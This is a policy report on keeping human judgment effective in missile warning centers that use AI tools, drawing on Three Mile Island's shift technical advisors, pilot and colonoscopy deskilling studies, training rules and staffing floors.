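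Audits would still show how often the AI is wrong and on what kinds of question, including questions nobody had thought important. Auditors could also insert known errors to find out whether analysts notice them. A small audit would therefore complement re-derivation of key judgments, but if it checked 5 percent of judgments and found 80 percent of the errors in them, it would have only a 4 percent chance of catching any particular error.

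Someone also has to be willing to carry out the audit. Intelligence analysts almost always conduct a full review after a notable US strike. As of early July 2026, military leaders had not ordered one for Minab, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an intelligence assessment of strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump.

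Two hours is far too long when a missile is in flight and crews have time only for quick separate ratings. They could still do the full re-derivation afterward, using recorded data. A crew at the Missile Warning Center could re-examine a few dozen past events with the software's labels hidden. This would show how often people and software disagree in ordinary cases, though ordinary launches may be a poor guide to a large attack.

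### What if the machine is right?

People who redo a machine's work may wrongly overrule it. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship.

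More general evidence supports this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding people tended to lower performance. But in most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's advice before making the final decision, and nobody investigated disagreements.

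The rule for settling disagreements makes a large difference. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 20 of 500 key judgments. Suppose all 500 are yes-or-no questions, and the analyst who redoes them catches 16 of the AI's errors but gets 5 percent of the other 480 wrong. The analyst would then make 28 errors, 4 shared with the AI and 24 new ones, compared with the AI's 20. The two would disagree on 40 judgments, the 16 caught errors and the 24 new ones. The last column below repeats the calculation for an AI that is wrong on only one of the 500.

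| Rule | Errors left if the AI makes 20 | Errors left if the AI makes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 20 | 1 |
| Always accept the analyst's answer | 28 | 25 |
| A third person settles disagreements and is right 90% of the time | 8 | 3 |
| A third person settles disagreements and is right 99% of the time | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

An analyst who is worse than the AI can still greatly improve the final result, as long as they make different mistakes and a third person can usually tell who is right. But the objection is correct about a very good AI. In the last column, the staff would have to examine about 26 disagreements to find one error, and a third person who was right only 90 percent of the time would introduce more errors than they corrected.

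The third person therefore needs further evidence. A new satellite image, a call to a sensor site or a translator's reading of the original intercept could settle a question that discussion alone might not. The third person should also know how the AI has performed on similar questions, but the analyst who redoes the judgment should not, because knowing the record might discourage them from disagreeing with the AI.

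If a staff recorded who turned out to be right when its analysts and the AI disagreed, it could stop redoing the kinds of judgment that the AI nearly always got right. The staff might learn, for example, that the AI identifies missile types better than the analysts do but often misreads military exercises. Analysts would still have to redo the judgment "This is an attack", because no AI has a record of judging real nuclear attacks.

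## What became of the independent adviser added to reactor shifts after Three Mile Island?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the engineering knowledge of the adviser, called the shift technical advisor, in the control room, but from 1985 it no longer required a separate person to provide it. A plant could give the role to one of the senior operators the adviser was supposed to help. The post is probably the closest real model for an officer who questions a warning crew's assessment and has no operating duties.

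### What the operators missed

On March 28, 1979, the Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A control room light went out when the system ordered the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

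They also misread the water level. The reactor was short of water, but steam elsewhere in the system kept the level high in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The crew had been trained not to overfill this tank, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The instruments showed pressure low enough for water at the measured temperature to boil. The crew did not realize in time what this meant, and about half the core melted.

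A shift supervisor who arrived about two hours into the accident suspected the valve, and the crew closed a backup valve in the same line. He was an experienced operator, so this is better evidence for bringing in someone new than for requiring an engineering degree. But extra people can also get in the way. Several times during the accident, staff had to clear the crowded control room by force so the operators could work.

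### The job regulators created

Four months later, the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (NUREG-0578, 1979) considered four ways to improve diagnosis in the control room. Plants could train operators better, add a technically trained person to each shift, put engineers on call, or install better computers and displays. The task force chose the extra person. It rejected engineers on call because it thought the advice would be most valuable early in an event. It liked the ideas of better training and better equipment, but concluded that neither would provide someone dedicated to monitoring safety.

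The NRC included the post in NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of requirements arising from the accident. In a later licensing case, NRC (1982) staff told the judges that they would assess advisers using that document and two letters from 1979. Together these set out the job:

- **Qualifications:** The adviser needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent in science or engineering, and training in how that particular plant behaves in an accident. The training had to go beyond written procedures and cover combinations of equipment failures and operator errors.
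- **Duties:** In an emergency, the adviser diagnosed the problem and advised the shift supervisor. On ordinary days, the adviser studied past failures and mistakes at that plant and similar ones.
- **Limits:** The adviser could not operate the controls or supervise operators.
- **Speed:** The adviser had to reach the control room within ten minutes of a call. Between calls, an adviser on site could be asleep.

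The staff had two reasons for keeping the adviser away from the controls. First, a control room normally had only three operators, enough to run the plant in an emergency but too few to have time to stand back and assess it. Giving the senior operator more training would not solve this, because that person would be busy directing the others. Second, operators were responsible for both safety and continuous power production, and the staff wanted someone whose judgment would not be distorted by the commercial pressure to keep producing power.

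The adviser's independence was limited from the beginning. In October 1979 the staff decided that independence from the plant's operating department was desirable but not necessary, although the shift supervisor's immediate boss could not serve as the adviser. In an emergency the adviser reported to the shift supervisor, because the staff did not want to dilute command. This meant that a supervisor who had misread the plant could overrule the adviser.

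### The argument for merging the jobs

The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), supported combining the adviser's job with a senior operator's as early as December 1982. The committee endorsed a rule the NRC drafted along these lines in 1983, though it noted that the rule moved away from having an adviser independent of the operations staff.

The main argument in ACRS (1984) was that higher qualifications would bring better pay and status, which would attract better people to control rooms. One committee member, David Ward, wanted to abolish the separate post eventually and require shift supervisors to have engineering degrees. He thought it better to combine engineering ability with authority than to have another engineer act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency.

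Another member, Jesse Ebersole, disagreed. He accepted that some of the new advisers were so inexperienced that they could make a control room less safe. But he thought a merged role would lose the view of a third party, and pointed to the Air Florida jet that crashed into a bridge in Washington in 1982. He believed a third person in the cockpit, with a different perspective, would have prevented the accident.

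NRC (1984) staff asked the lead crash investigator, who said a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. They also cited a presidential task force that had found two-person crews safe. The staff conceded that someone in a merged role would find it harder to keep a different perspective, but thought operating experience and greater acceptance by the reactor crew would compensate.

The crash is weaker evidence for either side than it first appears. The copilot had already questioned the instrument readings during the takeoff run, but the captain continued, so the accident is mainly a warning that the person in charge may not listen to doubts.

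The NRC adopted the merger as an option in 1985. Its *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986), also known as Generic Letter 86-04, encouraged plants to combine the roles, with the eventual goal of having the shift supervisor hold both. By contrast, in 1979 the NRC had barred the supervisor's own boss from being the adviser. Plants could still keep a separate adviser, who was supposed to rotate with a shift, read the plant logs, and join the crew's handovers and training.

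### How plants used their advisers

The best evidence is a May 1991 staff survey, which the NRC described in a January 1992 paper. Partlow enclosed that paper with *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (1992), a letter to the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant. Of 111 reactor units, 32 used only the merged role and 79 had a separate adviser. At 20 of those 79, the adviser was on call, sometimes for 24 hours with a bed on site, and spent much of the time outside the control room. That left 59 units, or 53 percent of the total, with a separate adviser who was not on call.

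Separate advisers often had trouble becoming part of the crew. Many trained apart from the operators they would advise, and staff at several plants appeared to lack confidence in them. At 15 plants, their duties gave them no significant part in the shift's work, so an adviser might enter an emergency without knowing which equipment was already out of service.

In the merged role, a senior operator who switched to advising could leave too few people to direct the crew, read out procedures and work the controls. Some of these operators also had to notify outside authorities during an event. The NRC staff found that one person could struggle to carry out emergency procedures while also assessing the "big picture". The staff had raised much the same objection in 1979.

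Even a separate adviser could be diverted to other tasks. In June 1991, lightning cut outside power and normal telephone service at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts. After the crew had stabilized the plant, the shift supervisor sent the adviser to another room to telephone the plant manager. Vermont Yankee planned to use its adviser as leader of the fire brigade, arguing that this made the best use of the person's knowledge. The NRC staff replied that a fire might cause the kind of accident the adviser was there to assess. But they took no action while reviewing the policy, so the plant could continue the arrangement.

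An incident at the Robinson plant in April 1994 is a small example of the role working. All the licensed operators left the area around the controls while the reactor was at full power. The adviser, who had no operator's license, noticed and told the last one to go back. That operator had been gone for 5 to 10 seconds, according to NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements*. Speaking up in this case was much easier than telling a crew that it had misunderstood an accident.

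The 1991 survey recorded how plants arranged the job, but not how many errors advisers caught. No published study appears to compare diagnosis by advisers in separate and merged roles. According to NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, the agency later closed its wider inquiry into shift staffing without new requirements because it concluded that it had too little evidence to justify them.

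### What remained by 2026

| Part of the 1979 role | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge and accident training | Kept, in either a separate adviser or a qualified senior operator |
| Arrival within ten minutes | Kept for separate advisers, some of whom were on call |
| A separate person on the shift | Optional from 1985 |
| No control or command duties | Kept for separate advisers, dropped for merged ones |
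| Freedom from responsibility for power production | Kept in part for separate advisers, lost in the merged role |

The adviser's post still exists. *Roles and Responsibilities of On-Shift Personnel*, a set of unofficial study notes for operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey, lists the ten-minute rule and cites an exam question from 2023. The limit is 30 minutes when the reactor is cold or has no fuel in it.

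In 2021 the NRC approved a staffing plan from NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, under which three licensed operators could run up to 12 reactors from one control room with no shift technical advisor. NuScale argued that the reactors could cool themselves after an accident without operator action, and it tested three-person crews in a simulator. No NuScale plant is operating yet, so no crew has used this arrangement in a real emergency. In October 2024 the NRC proposed rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would require applicants to describe how engineering expertise would be available to the crew but would not require a separate adviser in the control room.

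Plants have therefore kept more of the adviser's expertise than of the adviser's independence. Supporters of the merger could reasonably argue that independence was never the main goal, since the NRC introduced the post in 1979 as a quick way to add expertise while it improved training and displays. An operator who understands reactor physics may also need less correction, and nothing published shows that plants with merged roles were less safe. But better training does not give a busy supervisor time to stand back, and a supervisor who has already settled on the wrong explanation is badly placed to question it.

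### An adviser in a missile warning center

An equivalent officer could sit in the Missile Warning Center or beside the NORAD director, with the sole task of asking whether the current assessment could be wrong. No public source describes such a post today, so the sketch below is based on the reactor experience and past false alarms.

The officer would have a separate screen showing each sensor's data before any software combined it, and whether the sensor was working. The officer would also have a telephone line to the sensor sites and a list of tests in progress. Without these, the officer would be like the second crew member in the flight simulator experiments, who watched the same screen as the first and made no significant difference.

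When an alert came in, the officer would work through a few questions:

1. Is anyone running a test or repairing equipment that could have produced this?
2. Which sensors should be able to see the missiles by now, and do they?
3. Do the other command posts show the same thing, and does their information come from the same computer?
4. Does the pattern make sense as an attack?

The second question would have helped in June 1980, when Strategic Air Command could not check for itself whether the northern radars had detected missiles. An adviser with a line to the radar sites could have found out within a minute or so that they had detected nothing.

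The officer would report any objection to the director, who would have to include it in the next message. Like the reactor adviser, the officer would have no power to stop the warning. This is a weakness if the director is stubborn, but it avoids the risks of a veto.

The warning officer's reporting line needs a compromise. A reactor adviser from outside the operations department could be more objective, but needed the crew's trust to have any influence. The warning officer could answer to the director during a shift, while someone outside the center wrote the officer's evaluations and decided on promotions. The director could then ignore the officer's doubts but could not punish the officer for raising them.

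The officer should study sensor faults, software errors and old false alarms separately from the crew, because people who train together tend to make the same mistakes. But the reactor survey suggests that an adviser who trains only apart from the crew will be a stranger to them in an emergency. The officer should therefore join the crew's simulator exercises too, and preferably have already served on a warning crew. On quiet shifts, the officer could review recent doubtful reports, much as the reactor adviser reviewed past failures. This would also make it harder to treat the officer as an extra crew member.

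Staffing the post around the clock would take at least five people. That is a modest number for a national warning center, but each person would need experience that is already scarce.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Reactor | Missile warning center |
|---|---|---|
| Time to question a diagnosis | More than two hours at Three Mile Island | 0 to 24 minutes between alert and last useful launch order |
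| Real events | Few serious accidents | Thousands of missile launches, but no nuclear attack |
| Testing | Simulators based on known physics | Recorded launches and invented attacks |
| Safe response when in doubt | Usually to shut down and keep cooling the core | None that is safe in every case |

The largest difference is time. An adviser who reached the Three Mile Island control room after ten minutes would still have had more than two hours before anyone closed off the leaking line. In a submarine missile attack, ten minutes could be all the time available for a decision. An on-call adviser would arrive too late to help, so the warning officer would have to be at the console already and answer in seconds. Even in an ICBM attack, the officer could probably finish only the first few checks before the emergency conference began.

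Reactor advisers also deal with a machine governed by physical laws, whereas a warning crew may face an adversary who tries to deceive it, for example by disguising an attack as a familiar false alarm. A mistaken objection could do more harm in nuclear warning than at a reactor, where operators can often take a precaution while they investigate.

Advisers at a warning center would have more real events to learn from than reactor advisers, who might go through a whole career without a serious accident. Warning advisers could assess hundreds of ordinary launches a year and soon learn whether they had judged each missile's type or destination correctly. This practice would expose any adviser who objected to everything or to nothing, though it would not show how well an adviser could recognize a nuclear attack.

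Commanders could also measure whether the adviser improves the result, which the NRC's survey did not do. They could give similar crews, some with an adviser and some without, the same recorded events and invented false alarms, and compare the final reports. This would take many trials. If crews with an adviser caught 45 of 50 false alarms, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent, so crews without one that caught 40 of 50 might be just as good. The trials should include genuine launches too, because an adviser who caught five more false alarms but cast doubt on ten real missiles would have made the center perform worse.

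## Can required practice keep people able to work without automation?

Required practice can probably keep people able to work without automation, but only if it covers diagnosing problems as well as routine operation. The evidence comes mostly from pilots and doctors. Warning centers need the same ability because separate ratings, re-derivation and an adviser on shift all depend on someone being able to read sensor data without the software's help.

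### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, who spends most of the time watching and gets out of practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job is harder than normal.

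People also need to use knowledge often to recall it quickly, and Bainbridge thought they would forget most classroom teaching unless it came with practical exercises. Some of her contemporaries worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Warning centers could face the same problem when crews who learned on older equipment leave and recruits start with more automated tools.

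An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A warning officer whose software fails during an attack would not have that time.

Watching an automated system is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that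 the problems remained.

### Which skills fade

| | In a cockpit | In a warning center |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Holding an altitude with the controls | Working the console and reporting by voice |
| Knowledge | Knowing how the plane behaves near a stall | Knowing which radars should see a missile, and when |
| Judgment | Realizing that an instrument is wrong | Realizing that a reported attack is false |

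Hand skills last longest without practice. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of what came next.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in people who fly regularly but with automation. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

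The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off. Their navigation was worse. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practiced it. Without the flight computer, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

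The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not compare. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

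Noticing a problem was much easier than diagnosing it. Warning crews depend on the ability to diagnose problems. In 1979 and 1980, for example, officers recognized false alarms by comparing a display with other sources.

The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the errors. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, which is some evidence that it did. Mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in these errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer navigated.

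Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others when the instruments failed, perhaps because that training used a few familiar failures. An organization can therefore require practice that helps very little.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognized that it had stalled, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

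French investigators reported in 2012 that neither copilot of Air France Flight 447 had been trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. On this finding, the copilots had never been taught the skill they are often said to have lost to automation. Reliable autopilots had made the training seem unnecessary. Handling was only part of the problem, because the crew did not work out what the plane was doing even though the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute.

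### Doctors who get used to AI

Medicine allows a more direct test, because doctors can do the same examination with and without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The data are compatible with a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

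The study did not assign patients at random, so some of the drop may have come from differences between the patients, the season or a trend that had already begun. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises these objections and calls the finding an early signal. Its search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a February 2026 comment, also urges caution.

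*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI software. The researchers followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

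| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

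Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI in some examinations while still using it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear once people work unaided again. If so, that is encouraging for required practice but less so for emergencies, because a warning crew whose software failed would, like the Polish doctors, still have been using it until then.

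### What regulators require and what they recommend

US airlines must train pilots in some manual flying, but how much they fly by hand on ordinary flights is largely up to them. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. The alert was only advice, but in November the FAA published a binding rule on training, with which airlines had to comply by 2019. The current version, in eCFR's *Pilots*, a section of the online federal code, lists five exercises for a full flight simulator: slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, a departure and arrival on instruments, recovery from extreme positions, and recovery from a bounced landing. Pilots must do the first three under manual control, including the loss of reliable airspeed, which is close to what happened on Air France 447.

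The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined what the advice had achieved. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time but had no industry-wide data, and it had not checked whether its alert had changed anything. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analyzed how often their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew.

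Pilots could avoid manual flying even in tests. A pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Pilots' accounts of how much they practiced were also a poor guide to their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on basic maneuvers ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

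FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular of guidance for airlines, goes further than the 2013 alert but is not binding either:

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| The five simulator exercises | Required |
| Flying whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically | Encouraged, with the captain deciding when it is safe |
| Unexpected scenarios in training and tests | Recommended, because pilots know many standard exercises too well |
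| A fixed number of hand-flown hours per month | Discouraged, unless scientific evidence supports the number |

The FAA's caution about quotas is reasonable, since ten hours of easy flying may teach less than one difficult approach. But if the advice sets no number, an airline can satisfy it by doing almost nothing, as the audit found.

Reactor operators have firmer rules. To keep an active license in the United States, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Someone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. Their training cycle, which lasts up to two years, includes a written exam and practice, mostly in simulators, at controlling the plant in accidents such as a loss of cooling water.

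Chemical plants have a looser standard. The main federal safety rule for plants with highly hazardous chemicals requires refresher training at least every three years but sets no minimum amount of manual operation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical.

The reactor rules are probably the best model for a warning center because they require both recent work at the console and practice with simulated emergencies. But an operator can meet the quarterly minimum just by watching an automated plant, and a warning officer could meet a similar one by approving whatever the software reports.

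### Practicing for an event that has never happened

Warning crews see many missiles, but nobody has ever seen a large nuclear attack. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, describes this lack of real experience as a particular problem for armed forces, where a soldier may need to be ready for a task that nobody performs for real in an entire career.

People get less practice at detecting rare events and are also more likely to miss them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there.

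Other researchers objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses, and found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, many misses remained. A warning crew also works differently from someone searching a picture, because software or an alarm usually directs the crew's attention to an event.

A crew in a warning center might dismiss a real attack as another false alarm, or accept a serious software error because the software has been right thousands of times. Both events are rare, and training that covers only one could make crews worse at recognizing the other.

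Because real threats are rare, airport screening software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were tests. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and the software produces a score for each of them. Wolfe's later experiments support the general idea, since short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. But people in such experiments mostly become more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. An extra bag search takes only a few minutes, but a false report of a nuclear attack could be disastrous.

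The share of exercises that simulate an attack therefore matters. In the earlier example, attacks were so rare that only about 1 percent of a single sensor's alarms were correct. If half of all training scenarios were attacks, 99.9 percent of the same sensor's alarms would be correct. A crew could learn in training that an alarm almost always means an attack, and assume the same on duty.

Instructors can limit this by making most training alarms false and adding ordinary launches. They would then need more sessions to include enough attacks. They could also score whether crews correctly describe what each sensor shows, because that score does not depend on how common attacks are.

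### A practice program for warning crews

New crew members would first learn to classify ordinary launches themselves from sensor data, and only then use the AI. Airbus made a similar change in 2014, when it announced that the first simulator session for its new A350 would be manual flying.

To practice working without AI, each officer could classify ten recorded launches a month with the software's labels hidden, then compare the answers with what the center later learned. After a year, the score of an officer who was right 90 percent of the time would be accurate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large decline in skill but not a small one. Crews might well like the work, since Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

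Every month or two, a full crew would work through a realistic event in a simulator. The events should develop over time, because a crew that sees only the final picture cannot practice noticing that a radar track should have appeared two minutes ago. Some should have no clear answer. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each problem. In a warning center, the strategy might be the short list of questions suggested for the independent adviser.

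**Surprise tool failures.** During some exercises, the software would fail with no alert. It might drop one radar's data, repeat an old track or label a test as an attack. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that such failures are a better test than an obvious one like a blank screen, and that instructors should keep changing them. The failures should be limited to the simulator, because Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer in live use fail more often would lead operators to distrust it.

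Officers would state the probability of an attack, and instructors would score it by squaring its difference from the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 for a false alarm. Lower scores are better. In a false alarm, an officer who put the chance of an attack at 80 percent would score 0.64, and one who said 20 percent would score 0.04. The rule penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Instructors should also record what officers checked, because a crew can reach the right answer by luck.

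The studies of pilots and doctors do not establish how often warning crews would have to practice. The 1971 result suggests that four months without practice is too long for people to remember procedures. A center could start with monthly sessions, move some crews to a longer interval, and compare the two groups' scores on exercises new to both.

### What could go wrong

Practice takes people away from the console. If each officer practiced for four hours of a 40-hour week, the center would need about one extra person for every nine to cover the same shifts. Without the extra staff, managers will be tempted to run exercises on duty, when a real launch could happen during an exercise. Crews should practice off shift, with another crew fully responsible for live warning.

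Crews may also learn to pass the test instead of doing the job. Some airline pilots switched on the autopilot during evaluations, which was sensible because a mistake could hurt their careers, and US missile launch officers were caught cheating on proficiency exams in 2014. As with the separate confidence ratings, commanders could keep most practice scores out of promotion decisions. A smaller set of exercises, written by people outside the center and changed every time, could decide who qualifies to stand watch.

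The most dangerous mistake would be to confuse an exercise with an attack. In 1979, data from a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays as if it were real. Exercises therefore need their own computers, and it would be reckless to insert false missiles into the live system the way airports insert false images of guns into baggage scans to test screeners.

Separate computers do not prevent every such mistake. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency held an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

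Crews can also mistake a real attack for an exercise. When air traffic controllers called NORAD's northeastern sector about a hijacked plane on September 11, 2001, the person who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". The question took only seconds, but seconds matter in a submarine missile attack. A warning center can still surprise its crews with what happens in an exercise, as long as they know they are in one. They should enter a separate room for it and hear a fixed phrase at the start and end that is never used in a real warning.

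## Can staffing floors protect judgment in warning centers?

A staffing floor can keep enough people in a warning center, but it protects their judgment only if it also specifies the qualifications they need and which jobs one person may not combine. Two officers can't give separate ratings if one is absent, untrained or busy with a third person's work.

No published study appears to test staffing floors in missile warning. The best-documented decline is in the US nuclear missile force, whose officers are responsible for launching missiles, not assessing warnings. Nuclear reactors and air traffic control provide examples of how staffing floors work in practice.

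### Three kinds of floor

| Floor | Invented example | How a center could meet it while judgment declines |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty | Four officers on every shift | One officer does two jobs, or is too tired to notice much |
| People assigned to the unit | 24 officers on the books | Several are trainees, on loan or waiting for a clearance |
| People with a given qualification | 12 officers certified to assess a launch unaided | The test rewards memorizing, or people cheat on it |

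An independent review of US nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014) describes how a fully staffed unit can lack experience. The reviewers repeatedly saw charts showing "100% manning". In one case they considered fairly typical, a unit had 40 percent of its authorized journeymen and supervisors but 140 percent of its apprentices.

For example, a unit authorized 40 experienced people and 60 apprentices would then have 16 experienced people and 84 apprentices. The total would still be 100, but each experienced person would have about five apprentices to supervise instead of one or two. The reviewers found that experienced staff were often too busy to qualify the apprentices, so the imbalance could persist. Commanders could have reported lower readiness but were usually reluctant to.

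### How many people one post needs

Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. Suppose an officer works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, after six weeks of leave and holidays and one week of sickness. If training takes four hours of each week, the officer has 45 × 36, or 1,620, hours at the console. Dividing 8,760 by 1,620 gives 5.4, so the post needs six people.

| People per post | Console hours each must work per year | Effect over 45 working weeks |
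|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,460 | Full training, with some hours to spare |
| 5 | 1,752 | About one hour of training a week |
| 4 | 2,190 | No training, and a working week of almost 49 hours |

Four or five people are still enough to keep the console staffed at all times, so meeting a staffing floor for people on duty would not show whether the center had given up most of its training.

Turnover further raises the number of people needed. If two of the six leave each year and each replacement takes four months to qualify, the post loses the equivalent of two-thirds of a person and needs seven. Such delays are realistic. At some nuclear units, the program that screens people for nuclear duties rejected 40 to 50 percent of those assigned, and each rejection could leave a position empty for 60 to 90 days.

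By the same calculation, a crew of three needs 16.2 people, which rounds up to 17, but this is enough only if everyone can fill every post. If each post requires its own qualification, the center needs six people per post, or 18 in total.

### The missile force kept its crews full

On August 30, 2007, the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Nobody noticed the missing warheads for 36 hours. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, made 16 recommendations. The Air Force's civilian secretary and top general resigned after another mistake, a shipment of nuclear-related parts to Taiwan, was discovered in 2008.

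The Air Force reorganized its nuclear units and inspected them more often. According to the Department of Defense review, this repaired some broken procedures, but senior leaders' attention soon faded while the inspections multiplied. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar exercises, which took more than 100 days.

Launch officers also had good reasons to leave the console. A crew member served about eight 24-hour alerts a month in an underground launch center, while an instructor served two. Officers believed, with considerable evidence, that spending less time on crew duty improved their chances of staying in the missile field. Bomber copilots, by contrast, had reason to keep flying because they needed 600 hours to become aircraft commanders. The missile force filled its consoles, but its career system moved the best officers off crew duty.

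Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed an inspection in the summer of 2013. In October it passed another with a "perfect score", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Wing Aces Nuclear Inspection*. Launch officers at the base were cheating on their proficiency exam in August and September, between the two inspections.

The Air Force learned of the cheating only because agents investigating alleged drug use found test material on officers' phones, as Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*, reported. The number of officers involved changed as the investigation went on:

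| Date | Number | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2014 | 34 | Launch officers implicated at first |
| Later in January | 92 | Crew members implicated |
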